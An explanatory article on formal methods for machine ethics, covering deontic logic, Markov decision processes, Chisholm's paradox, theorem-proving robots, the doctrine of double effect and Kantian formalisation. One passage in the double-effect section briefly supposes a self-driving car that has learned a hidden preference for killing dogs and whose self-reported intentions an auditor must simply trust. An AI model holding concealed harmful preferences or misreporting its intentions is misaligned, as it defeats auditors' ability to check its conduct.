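# Formal logic and mathematical models for specifying machine ethics

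## What it means to specify ethical behaviour formally

Machine ethics studies how machines behave towards people and other machines. Its practical aim is to build artificial agents (programs or robots that perceive their surroundings and act on them) whose behaviour people find morally acceptable. Logic-based methods have dominated the field for most of its history, as Knoks and Slavkovik observe in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026). More recently, many researchers have turned to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

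Either approach requires someone to write a formal specification, which is a description of what the agent may and may not do in a form that a computer can process. Logic-based frameworks represent it as sentences about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Numerical frameworks represent it as states, probabilities and values, and compute the best behaviour from them.

### Ethics built in and ethics represented

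A machine can behave well without containing any description of ethics. The philosopher James Moor drew the distinction that most of the field still uses. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with ethical impact agents, whose actions merely have good or bad effects. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design. Moor's examples are cash machines, which must pay out the right amount, and the devices that warn pilots when the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about varied situations and can resolve conflicts between principles. Full ethical agents would also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as adult humans do. Moor thought that robot ethics should aim at explicit agents, since full agents might never exist and anyone who settled for implicit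 ones would be "content with too little".

A delivery robot that has to cross roads is an implicit ethical agent if its motor cannot exceed walking pace near a crossing, and an explicit one if it stores the norm "crossing fast is forbidden" and tests its plans against it.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, wanted a sharper distinction that an outside observer could apply without inspecting the machine's internal reasoning. On their account, an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate it. Their formal definition depends on which actions would count as evidence of a defect. For an implicit agent, the forbidden actions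 are exactly those that would indicate a defect. An explicit agent must be able to take at least one forbidden action that would not indicate a defect, so no machine can satisfy both conditions in the same situation.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue that a machine that receives a table of numbers for possible outcomes and calculates the action with the highest utility is only implicitly ethical, because it doesn't reason autonomously about the ethics of its choice. This doesn't favour logic over numerical frameworks, because they also count as implicitly ethical a robot whose developers can prove that it will never push a toddler downstairs. Their test depends on whether the machine's behaviour is unpredictable, so a logic-based system with a proof of good behaviour fails it just as a utility calculator does. Their motive is partly legal, since a defective product falls under product liability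 and an autonomous decision may not, and the test makes sense for that purpose.

Moor's looser distinction is more useful for comparing ways of writing specifications. It depends on whether norms or moral values appear in the machine in a form that designers can read and change. A stored prohibition meets this criterion, as does a labelled entry for harm in a table of values. Many deployed systems may not. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, judges that most current AI applications, from autonomous vehicles to content filters, are implicit agents because their moral behaviour consists of hard-coded safety constraints. That reason fits a content filter with a fixed list better than it fits a system whose behaviour came from training.

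### Derivation and optimisation

Logic is a branch of mathematics, with axioms, theorems, and models made of sets and relations, so the common labels for the two families, "formal logic" and "mathematical models", are slightly misleading. The families differ in what a computer does with the specification. Given sentences, the computer derives what follows from them or checks whether a proposed behaviour makes them all true, whereas given quantities, it searches for the behaviour that maximises some total.

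The difference roughly matches one that philosophers draw between two sets of moral words. Knoks and Slavkovik note that right and wrong leave no neutral ground between them and, unlike good and bad, do not come in degrees. Whether an option is good also depends on the alternatives to it. Sentences suit right and wrong, and numbers suit good and bad, though a logic can also rank situations from better to worse and a large enough penalty can imitate a prohibition.

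### Obligation, permission and prohibition as operators

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with norms. It took shape as a symbolic discipline with two works that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. It adds to ordinary logic an operator O, where Op reads "it is obligatory that p" and p is any sentence. The other two operators need no separate treatment, because O and negation (¬) define them:

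- Pp, "it is permitted that p", means ¬O¬p: there is no obligation that p be false.
- Fp, "it is forbidden that p", means O¬p: there is an obligation that p be false.

The best-known system is standard deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), which its authors revised in November 2026, sets it out as ordinary propositional logic plus three principles:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, so is its second part.
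- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Obligations never conflict.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then so is Op.

The usual interpretation uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might go. Relative to any given world, at least one world is acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory in the given world holds there. A statement p is obligatory if it is true in all the acceptable worlds, permitted if it is true in at least one, and forbidden if it is true in none. The actual world need not be acceptable, so Op ("p is obligatory") does not imply p, and a robot can break an obligation it has.

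The designer can use p to describe a single action ("the robot crosses fast"), a plan, or a complete history of a run. Some logics attach norms directly to actions, which they treat as steps from one state to another. In a 1988 system described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an action is forbidden if performing it necessarily leads to a state marked as a violation. Later logicians separated norms about the end state from norms about everything on the way there. For the robot, "nobody is hurt when it reaches the far kerb" is a norm about the end state, while "it never exceeds walking pace on the road" is about the way there. In each case, a logic-based specification describes behaviour using sentences that are true or false of it.

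### Behaviour as a policy over states

The standard numerical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five ingredients:

- a set of states, each describing the situation the agent may be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a number for each such transition, negative if it is a penalty;
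- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 is worth 90 if it comes one step later and 81 if it comes two steps later. A policy, written π, assigns an action to every state. Its value from a starting state s is the expected discounted total of the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on that the agent receives by following it:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

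Here E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An optimal policy is one with the highest value. If the designer knows the probabilities, a computer can calculate an optimal policy directly. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to discover good actions by trying them.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Earlier events affect them only if they are included in the state. This matters for ethics because what an agent ought to do often depends on the past. If a robot ought to return to someone whose parcel it damaged, then "has damaged a parcel" must be part of the state, or no policy over those states can take the damage into account.

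### One crossing, specified twice

Suppose the robot is at a kerb. It can cross fast, which saves 10 seconds but carries a 0.001 chance of hitting someone, or it can wait until it is safe to cross.

A logic-based specification can consist of a single norm, F(fast), which is defined as O¬fast. Waiting is the only alternative, so "if the robot does not cross fast, it waits" is a law of this small model. By necessitation that conditional is obligatory, and principle K then gives O(wait). A program can also check plans against the norm. For example, it rejects "cross fast, deliver, return" because that plan makes "fast" true. This reasoning uses neither the 10 seconds nor the 0.001.

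The numerical version measures every outcome in seconds lost. Waiting loses 10 seconds. Crossing fast loses nothing with probability 0.999 and H seconds with probability 0.001, where H is the number of lost seconds that the designer counts as equally bad as hitting someone. The expected loss from crossing fast is therefore 0.001 × H seconds, so a robot that minimises expected loss crosses fast whenever H is below 10,000. At H = 5,000 it crosses, because the expected loss is 5 seconds less than the loss from waiting. At H = 1,000,000 it waits, because crossing fast has an expected loss of 1,000 seconds.

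A fleet that makes 10,000 fast crossings a day would hit ten people a day on average to save about 28 hours. The threshold also depends on other parameters. If the model registers the harm one step later than the delay, and γ is 0.9, the robot will cross fast for any collision penalty up to about 11,111 seconds. A designer might have chosen that γ for reasons unrelated to safety.

In the standard interpretation, the logic can't replace the explicit norm with one derived from a ranking of outcomes. If worlds where nobody is hurt are better than worlds where someone is, and sooner is otherwise better, then the best worlds are those in which the robot crosses fast and happens to hit nobody. Whatever holds in all the best worlds is obligatory, so crossing fast becomes a duty. The philosopher John Horty made this point with a gamble, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. An agent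 with $5 may bet it, and will either win another $5 or lose what he has. In all the best worlds he gambles and wins, so the standard account makes gambling obligatory. Some logicians reply that other interpretations of O may avoid the problem. But the standard one doesn't represent the odds, so a designer who uses it has to put the judgement about risk into the norms by hand.

### When the robot has already failed to stop

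A specification also has to cover what the robot should do after it has broken a norm. An obligation that applies only once another has been broken is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and these obligations gave standard deontic logic its most damaging problem. Roderick Chisholm published the puzzle in 1963, with a man who ought to go to help his neighbours and ought to tell them if he is coming. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* tells it with a broken promise and an apology. In a version for the robot, let s be "the robot stops" and h "the robot sounds its horn":

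1. The robot ought to stop: Os.
2. It ought to be that if the robot stops, it does not sound the horn: O(s → ¬h).
3. If the robot does not stop, it ought to sound the horn: ¬s → Oh.
4. The robot does not stop: ¬s.

These four sentences are sensible instructions, but they contradict each other under principles K and D. Applying K to sentences 1 and 2 gives O¬h, meaning that the robot ought not to sound the horn. Sentences 3 and 4 give Oh by ordinary inference, meaning that it ought to sound the horn. D turns Oh into ¬O¬h, which contradicts O¬h. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasons from these sentences could "prove" that the robot may accelerate, or that it must.

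Sentences 2 and 3 are both conditionals, but they are translated differently. Translating them the same way removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬s → h), it follows from sentence 1 alone. If sentence 2 instead becomes s → O¬h, it follows from sentence 4, because a conditional with a false first part is automatically true. Neither translation is faithful to the English, in which none of the four sentences follows from the others.

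Giving up principle D does not help much either. Oh and O¬h are then jointly consistent, but together with the remaining principles they still imply that everything is obligatory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. They also imply O(s ∧ h), that the robot ought to stop and sound the horn, which is the combination sentence 2 was meant to exclude. Almost all logicians now accept that standard deontic logic cannot represent sentences like the third one.

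Conditional deontic logics address this with a new operator, O(q | p), which means "given p, it is obligatory that q". It is true if q holds in all the best worlds among those where p holds. Suppose the robot's options are ranked with stopping silently at the top, sounding the horn without stopping in the middle, and neither stopping nor sounding the horn at the bottom. The robot then stops in the best worlds overall, is silent in the best worlds where it stops, and sounds the horn in the best worlds where it does not stop. All three norms are therefore true, and they are consistent with the robot failing to stop.

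The drawback is that O(h | ¬s) and ¬s no longer imply a plain Oh, which a robot needs in order to decide what to do now. Many logicians therefore allow that inference only once the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it. This suits a moving vehicle, whose duty is to stop while it still has room to brake. Once the braking distance has run out, it fails to stop in every world that remains open, so its duty is to sound the horn. Without the restriction, a robot that merely planned to drive on would already have a duty to sound the horn instead of a duty to stop. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to one theory of conditional obligation, arguing that people cannot get rid of an obligation just by intending to break it.

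Defeasible logics instead weaken the inference itself. A defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless a stronger rule or new information overrides it. In Daniel Bonevac's 1998 proposal, the rule triggered by the facts (the robot has not stopped, so it ought to sound the horn) takes precedence over the one derived from the ideal. The four sentences then yield Oh and nothing that conflicts with it.

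Chisholm's puzzle is one reason to want defeasible rules, but the main reason is the broader fact that ordinary norms have exceptions. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch, and whose child starts to choke, ought to rush the child to hospital instead. Standard deontic logic cannot describe this case, because principle D rules out conflicting obligations. A simple list of absolute norms also cannot permit the robot to cross fast to get out of an ambulance's way.

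Treating Chisholm's case as one of defeasibility risks confusing a violated norm with an overridden one. If an exception overrides the duty to stop, the robot does nothing wrong by continuing, but in Chisholm's case the duty is still in force and the robot violates it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether Bonevac's approach can distinguish the two. A machine that has to report its own failures needs this distinction to keep a useful record.

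An MDP avoids Chisholm's contradiction because it treats "failed to stop" as one more state, to which the policy assigns an action. But it also doesn't represent stopping as the robot's obligation and sounding the horn as second best. Suppose that sounding the horn adds a nuisance penalty of 1 second and halves the chance of a collision to 0.0005. Crossing fast with the horn then has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.0005 × H, which is less than 10 for any H below 18,000. A robot that sets the harm of a collision at 15,000 seconds would have waited before, but now it sounds the horn and crosses.

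### The generic part and the domain content

Every specification of this kind has a generic part, which would stay the same in another field, and domain content, which would change. The generic part consists of a language and a solver. In the logic-based version of the crossing, these are deontic logic and a program that derives or checks sentences. In the numerical version, they are the form of an MDP and an algorithm that finds a good policy. The domain content is everything about roads and robots: the norm against crossing fast, the definition of "fast", the 0.001, the 10 seconds and the penalty H.

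Chisholm's contradiction is a fault in the generic part of a specification. It would also appear in a specification for a hospital robot, and more careful wording of the norms would not remove it. Setting the penalty for hitting a pedestrian at 5,000 seconds is a fault in the content, and the solver will correctly compute a policy from it that almost nobody would accept.

Replacing the generic part still leaves most of the work on content. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis, joins a norm-based adviser to a learning agent. Alcaraz acknowledges that this architecture needs explicit, structured norms, which users often have to write by hand. Finding the reasons that suspend a norm, and the further reasons that reinstate it, can be even harder, so Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts them automatically.

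## Deontic logic and theorem proving for robots

Since the mid-2000s, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute have tried to govern robots with a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of a given sentence from given premises. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible in a deontic logic selected by humans. Their main reason was trust, since a robot can pass every test its makers set and still misbehave afterwards, whereas what has been proved holds in every case where the premises are true.

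One group of premises formalises an ethical code, another defines non-ethical concepts such as time, medication and surgery, and a third describes the particular place, including details such as a hospital's floor plan. If the prover cannot determine whether an action is permissible, the robot stops and people finish the reasoning with an interactive tool. Because these people must be able to read the proofs, the team used natural deduction, a style of proof close to the way mathematicians argue.

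### Two robots in an intensive care unit

The worked example is set in a hospital in 2020, then fourteen years in the future. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but recovering. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but needs a very costly drug for extreme pain. R1 could end H1's life support to obtain organs for five other people ("term"). R2 could delay H2's drug to save the hospital money ("delay").

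Standard deontic logic is a poor fit here, because Op means only that p ought to be the case and leaves out who ought to bring it about. The team therefore took a logic from John Horty, whose gambling example appeared earlier, in the axiomatised form that Murakami gave it in 2004. It has one operator for action and one for an agent's duty:

- Δ(R, p): robot R sees to it that p.
- ⊙(R, p): robot R ought to see to it that p.

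The team wrote four rival codes, J, O, J\* and O\*, and ranked the four possible outcomes. In the best outcome, marked +!!, H1 stays on life support and H2 gets the drug on time. In the worst, R1 ends the life support and R2 withholds the drug. They then asked whether +!! follows from each code.

| Code | R1's duty | R2's duty | Does +!! follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | end life support | none stated | no |
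| O | none stated | give the drug on time | no |
| J\* | end life support | delay the drug | no |
| O\* | continue life support | give the drug on time | yes |

The proof for O\* is short. O\* includes O, which gives ⊙(R2, ¬delay), and adds ⊙(R1, ¬term). The proof also assumes that the robots fulfil every "stringent" obligation, meaning one that they ought to see to it that they have. If both duties are stringent, then Δ(R2, ¬delay) and Δ(R1, ¬term) follow, and together they define the best outcome. Under O, the same reasoning applies only to R2. R1 may still kill its patient, so +!! cannot be proved.

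*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes this as using the proof system Athena to decide which code should be operative. That is true only in a limited sense, because people had already labelled the outcomes. If a hospital manager had given the label +!! to the outcome with the organs and the savings, the same queries would have returned "yes" for J\* alone. The proof also assumes that the robots do their duty, so it cannot show that they will. The exercise is more useful for finding gaps in a code. Code O looks decent, but the failed query shows, before anyone installs it, that it leaves R1 unregulated.

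Bringsjord and colleagues admitted a larger gap in their method, which had no provision for what to do after somebody has broken an obligation. The method aimed at robots that take only permissible actions and perform all their obligatory ones, but human colleagues in a hospital will certainly break some obligations, which brings back Chisholm's paradox. They were less worried about speed, because they expected no application to need more than about four million sentences, which provers could already handle.

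### Adding time, belief and intention

The hospital logic cannot express that a robot believes a patient is in pain, or that it intends to cause harm. The team's later work therefore uses a richer system, the deontic cognitive event calculus. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) set out and applied this system in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. The system's core is the event calculus, a set of axioms about change. Events happen at particular times, and they start or end "fluents", conditions that hold for a while, such as "the trolley is on track 1".

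The calculus adds operators for mental states. K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows φ at time t, and B, D and I work the same way for belief, desire and intention. Obligation is written O(a, t, σ, φ), which means that in situation σ, agent a ought at time t to make φ true. Tying each obligation to a situation blocks the usual contradictions of standard deontic logic, according to the paper.

Ordinary predicates cannot adequately represent knowledge and belief. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, and Moe owns the knife, but the detective does not know that Moe is the killer. Ordinary logic allows "Moe" to replace "the owner of the knife" in any sentence, so it would follow that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts the premises. The team's prover, ShadowProver, prevents this substitution by replacing each statement about a mental state with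 an opaque symbol before it applies ordinary logic. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) report in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* that researchers have used the calculus to model double effect, virtue ethics, and akrasia, which is giving in to a temptation to violate one's moral principles.

### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect, roughly, permits an action that causes harm as a side effect of doing enough good, but not one that uses harm as the means to that good. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose the doctrine partly because experiments by Hauser and others found that people's judgments about moral dilemmas tend to follow it, whatever their background.

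In the formal version, Γ is the system's background knowledge, ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove". The function μ(f, y) gives the utility of fluent f at time y. An action α by agent a at time t complies with the doctrine, up to a time horizon H, if it meets these conditions:

- F1. The action is not forbidden: Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)).
- F2. Its net utility exceeds a positive threshold γ. For each moment y after t, up to H, take the sum of μ(f, y) over the fluents that α starts, minus the sum over those that it ends. Γ must prove that the total is greater than γ.
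- F3a. The agent intends at least one good effect g: Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) for some y. Intending to end or prevent something bad also counts.
- F3b. The agent intends no bad effect b: Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for every y. Nor may it intend to end something good.
- F4. No bad effect is a means to a good one: Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)), where ▷ stands for "is a means to".

The informal version has one more clause, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. Formalising it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which the paper leaves for later.

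F4 needs a definition of "means". Under the paper's definition, the bad effect is a means to the good effect if the good effect no longer comes about once every sentence that mentions the things involved in the bad effect is deleted from Γ. The paper calls this definition "far from perfect", since it gives odd results when the same object figures in both effects.

In their trolley case, a runaway trolley on track 1 is heading for two people, P1 and P2, who cannot move in time. The agent can switch it to track 2, where it will kill P3. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has 0, and γ is 0.5. Nothing in Γ forbids switching, so F1 holds. If each death counts once, switching causes one death and prevents two, so the net gain is 1 and F2 holds.

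The intention comes from a premise that the agent ought to save P1 and P2. One rule of the calculus turns an obligation into an intention if the agent knows it is in the relevant situation and believes it has the obligation. The agent therefore intends that P1 and P2 survive, and no sentence in Γ yields an intention that P3 die, so F3a and F3b hold. To check F4, the program deletes P3. The trolley still leaves track 1, and P1 and P2 still survive, so P3's death is a side effect and switching complies.

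In the companion case there is no switch, and the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing P3 in front of it. Without P3 nothing stops the trolley, so pushing fails F4 and is ruled out, although it passes every other condition. The two scenarios needed 39 and 38 sentences of background knowledge, and the F4 checks took 0.49 and 0.055 seconds.

The intention clauses add little here, because the designers supplied the obligation from which the good intention follows. They matter more when the doctrine is used to check software that someone else wrote. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars have the same utilities and options, but one has learned to like killing dogs. Each has to hit either a dog or a person, and both hit the dog, but only the car without that preference complies with the doctrine. An auditor cannot tell the two apart unless the software exposes its intentions, and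 if the software reports them itself, the auditor has to trust that the reports are true.

### When the robot's sources disagree

The 2017 system could not handle uncertainty. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) added an "adjudicator", an agent that receives conflicting reports from other agents and must decide what to believe. It grades its beliefs with a multi-agent version of the system in *Strength Factors* (2017). At level 1, the adjudicator believes that at least one other agent believes φ. At level 2 it finds believing φ more reasonable than withholding judgement, and at level 3 more reasonable than believing ¬φ. Level 4 requires that every agent believe φ.

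In their military scenario, a NATO squad wants to destroy a former hospital where terrorists may be preparing an attack and civilians may be inside. The scenario treats the other clauses of double effect as settled, so the decision depends on whether the net utility is high enough. A high-altitude drone detects nobody, so there is no attack to avert, and the adjudicator holds at level 3 that the utility clause fails. A faulty low-altitude drone reports a person as both inside and not inside, and the level drops to 2. Wall-penetrating radar shows two people who seem to be assembling a weapon, which lowers it to 1. The squad then patches the low-altitude drone, which looks through a window and finds civilians with a car engine. The level returns to 3, and the adjudicator does not approve the strike.

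The verdict is right, but it rests partly on an error. The high-altitude drone wrongly found the building empty, so its report counted against the attack. Without that report, the final count would have been tied at one report each. The paper describes the adjudicator as weighing the strength of arguments, but its formal definition of "more reasonable" compares how many agents hold each belief. Only part of the reasoning had been implemented in ShadowProver.

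### A Kantian test in place of a list

People still have to supply the moral content of all these systems, whether as a code, a set of prohibitions or a duty to save P1 and P2. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, tried instead to derive principles from the requirement that an agent's reasons be coherent. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, formalises a procedure for judging actions, and objects that judging an action by listed axioms leaves out its purpose. Under a rule against harm, for example, a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient does wrong unless somebody adds an exception.

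The procedure is Immanuel Kant's Formula of the Universal Law, which requires acting only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Philosophers disagree about what counts as failing the test. Olson adopts the practical reading, on which a maxim fails if its action would no longer achieve its purpose if everyone acted on that maxim.

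The logic writes a maxim as For(φ₁, φ₂), where φ₁ is something the agent does or omits and φ₂ is the purpose. From For(φ₁, φ₂) it follows that the agent does φ₁, that the agent wills φ₂, and that φ₁ causes φ₂. In Olson's first case, Karli wants money to travel and considers promising Jan a repayment that she does not intend to make:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

To universalise the maxim, Olson replaces the names with variables. The agent, and anyone named in the purpose, becomes "everyone". Other people named in the action become "someone":

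∀a₁: Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂: Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))

In this world, everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The test supposes that Karli wills both this law and her own maxim, and looks for a contradiction. It needs three background facts:

- B1. Somebody other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- B2. A promise to repay brings in money only if the person who receives it believes it.
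- B3. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

B1 and the universal law imply that somebody makes a false promise. B3 then implies that nobody believes promises to repay, and B2 that no such promise brings in money, including Karli's. In this logic, whoever wills something also wills what it entails, so Karli wills that her promise will not get her the money. But in willing her maxim, she also wills that the promise will get her the money. Another rule excludes willing both a thing and its opposite, so the maxim is impermissible. Similar proofs show that murdering a rival for a job and never helping anyone are impermissible, while the surgeon's maxim passes the test.

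No premise states that lying is wrong, which is an advance on a list of prohibitions. But the result depends heavily on the factual premises. Without B3, the contradiction disappears and the test permits the false promise. B3 also means that a single liar anywhere destroys all trust in promises, though Olson concedes that promising survives occasional breaches and that the logic needs ways to express "few" and "most".

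The problem is worse than this concession suggests. If we add the true premise that someone has made a false promise to repay, B2 and B3 imply that no promise to repay ever brings in money. An honest borrower's maxim then also produces a contradiction, so the logic forbids honest borrowing.

The test's result also depends on how the maxim is worded. If the maxim describes Karli's murder of Jan as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", the test may permit it. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement.

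### How far the guarantee reaches

A proof checker would accept the proof against honest borrowing as readily as the one against lying, since each step follows from the premises. This is the main difficulty for the strongest claim of Bringsjord's programme, that "formal guarantees are readily available". Bringsjord and Govindarajulu make the claim in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, written with Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, which also includes an objection to it. They argue that every action of their machines is the conclusion of a proof or argument, so a checker can match each inference against the rules. They would put the ethical reasoning in the robot's operating system, where other software cannot bypass it.

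Louise Dennis, another co-author, replies that the knowledge engineering can be wrong even if the reasoning is right. Her example is a smart home that follows the doctrine of double effect and should turn on the lights for an evacuation at night. If the designers have recorded the lights' electricity use as an intended harm, the doctrine forbids switching them on. The prover will not correct this error, so somebody has to notice it and fix the entry.

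Even the formula for F1 illustrates the problem. The version printed in 2017 has an extra negation sign in front of O, so read literally, it requires that the system be unable to prove the action permitted. The extra sign is probably a typo, and the version above omits it, but a theorem prover would have used the formula as printed. F1 also reverses the burden of proof in the 2006 proposal, which required a robot to prove that its action was permissible. F1 requires only that there be no proof that the action is prohibited, so if the designers forget to enter a prohibition, the action counts as permitted.

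Bringsjord and colleagues leave the choice of ethical code to people. In 2006 they expressed no preference among ethical theories, and they advised against deploying robots in life-or-death situations for which nobody can state the governing principles in plain language. This division of labour is reasonable, but it makes "ethically correct" mean "correct according to the selected code", so even a robot running J\* would qualify.

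Perception is harder to set aside. Bringsjord and colleagues replied in 2021 that their reasoning starts only after other software has turned sensor data into formulas, a step they leave to specialists. In the hospital building, however, the morally decisive question was whether two men had a weapon or a car engine, and the sensor data determined the answer before any proof began. Adjudicating between conflicting reports helps if another sensor identifies the object correctly. The group continued this work in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, which concedes that deductive logic alone cannot adjudicate between conflicting arguments. Checking an inductive argument shows how well the reports support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be false.

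Supporters of the programme also argue that the alternatives are worse. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu hold that machine learning alone cannot automate ethics, because ethical principles are declarative statements that people must apply to circumstances not found in any past data. People do need a stated standard of fairness to call a system unfair, but the system does not have to contain that standard, as Moor's cash machines show. Proof also shares some of the weakness of testing, since the premise that H1 will die without life support comes from experience. The advantage of proof is that its premises are written down, so people can dispute them one at a time.

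Bringsjord and Govindarajulu have accepted part of the objection. With Nallur and Dennis, they recommend a formal approach for most current applications in which a machine's decisions have ethical impact. All four also call testing, consultation with the people affected and monitoring after deployment "currently essential", because it is often hard to tell when a principle applies to a concrete situation.

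## Plans tested against ethical principles

In the hospital example, people wrote codes that named the acts each robot had to perform or avoid. Designers can also describe what each act causes, without labelling it as required or forbidden. A program then predicts the result of a sequence of actions and tests that result against an ethical principle.

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) criticises an earlier program that had a rule against intentional killing. Its programmers had to state, action by action, which acts were intentional killings, so the program never worked this out from the facts. The 2017 framework instead uses four separate models: one of actions and their effects, one of causes, one of the Good (which outcomes have value) and one of the Right (which acts are permissible). The first two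 contain no ethics, so a designer can swap one moral theory for another without rewriting the description of the world.

These models use answer set programming, in which a programmer lists rules and a solver finds sets of statements that fit all of them. The solver can treat a statement as false when it cannot derive that statement, which is convenient but risky. Under the models' theory of rights, an event that involves people is bad if it negates a right, and good if the solver cannot derive that it does. If a designer forgets to record a violation, the model therefore classifies the event as good.

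Another reason to judge whole plans instead of single actions is that a utilitarian who judged each step alone could never accept a temporary loss, even one needed for a much larger gain later (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019, *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*).

### The situation calculus

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (2024), Limarga, Song and colleagues describe plans in the situation calculus, a logic of action and change that dates from 1958. Its fluents, like those of the event calculus, are conditions that actions can start or end. A situation is a history of actions. The starting situation is s₀, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. If a robot evacuates a building and then extinguishes a fire, the resulting situation is do(extinguish, do(evacuate, s₀)).

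For each action, the designer writes down when it is possible. For each fluent F, the designer writes a successor state axiom:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here γ⁺ gives the conditions under which action a makes F true, and γ⁻ those under which it makes F false. F holds after an action if the action made it true, or if F already held and the action did not make it false. For example, if only extinguishing ends a fire and no action starts one, the building burns after an action if and only if it burned before and the action was not "extinguish". The designer does not have to list everything each action leaves unchanged.

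### Principles that select plans

Limarga and colleagues treat an ethical principle as a function. Its inputs are the starting situation and a set Π of admissible plans, which the robot can carry out and which reach an acceptable goal. Its output is the subset of Π that the principle permits, which may be empty. Two of their five principles need a number for the goodness of each final state. The other three need a list of harmful conditions. A plan π in Π is permissible under each principle if it meets the following condition:

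- Utilitarianism: goodness(π) ≥ goodness(π′) for every plan π′ in Π.
- Hedonism: goodness(π) is greater than the goodness of the starting state.
- No New Harm: for every harm that is absent at the start, either it is absent after π or it is present after every plan in Π.
- Remove Harm: for every harm that is present at the start, either it is absent after π or it is present after every plan in Π.
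- Harm Avoidance: for every harm, either it is absent after π or it is present after every plan in Π.

Philosophers normally use "hedonism" for the view that only pleasure is good in itself, but here it means that any improvement is enough. The definitions imply that Harm Avoidance permits a plan exactly when No New Harm and Remove Harm both permit it.

### The robot in the burning building

A fire has started on the top floor of a building full of employees. The only robot there can extinguish the fire, evacuate the employees, or trigger the alarm and call the fire department. Employees will be injured unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage to the building grows as long as the fire burns. If the robot performs each action at most once, it has 15 possible plans, five starting with each action.

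If goodness depends only on how many employees escape injury, utilitarianism permits all five plans that begin with evacuation, including the one in which the robot evacuates everyone and lets the building burn. If the designer adds a reward for putting out the fire, utilitarianism permits four plans, in which the robot evacuates everyone and puts out the fire, in either order, and then may or may not make the call. The two orders tie only if the injuries from putting out the fire first count for exactly as much as the extra damage from evacuating first. A slightly different weight would make one order obligatory and the other forbidden.

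Limarga and colleagues ask when it is acceptable to let someone be injured to prevent severe structural damage, and they offer a method that avoids deciding how much damage would justify an injury. The robot first selects the safest plans, then chooses from these the plans that leave the building in the best state. This is a lexicographic priority, meaning that no amount of a lower value can outweigh any amount of a higher one. Two plans remain, "evacuate, extinguish" and "evacuate, extinguish, call".

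Hedonism permits no plan under any of these three valuations. This makes sense when only safety is valued, because nobody is injured at the start and no plan can improve on that. The result is harder to explain when extinguishing the fire earns a reward. Evacuating everyone and then putting out the fire would then seem to be an improvement, unless the damage in the meantime cancels the reward.

The three harm-based principles need only a list of harms:

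| What counts as harm | No New Harm | Remove Harm | Harm Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | evacuate first | all plans | evacuate first |
| Damage to the building | all plans | extinguish first | extinguish first |
| Both, equally | evacuate first | extinguish first | no plan |

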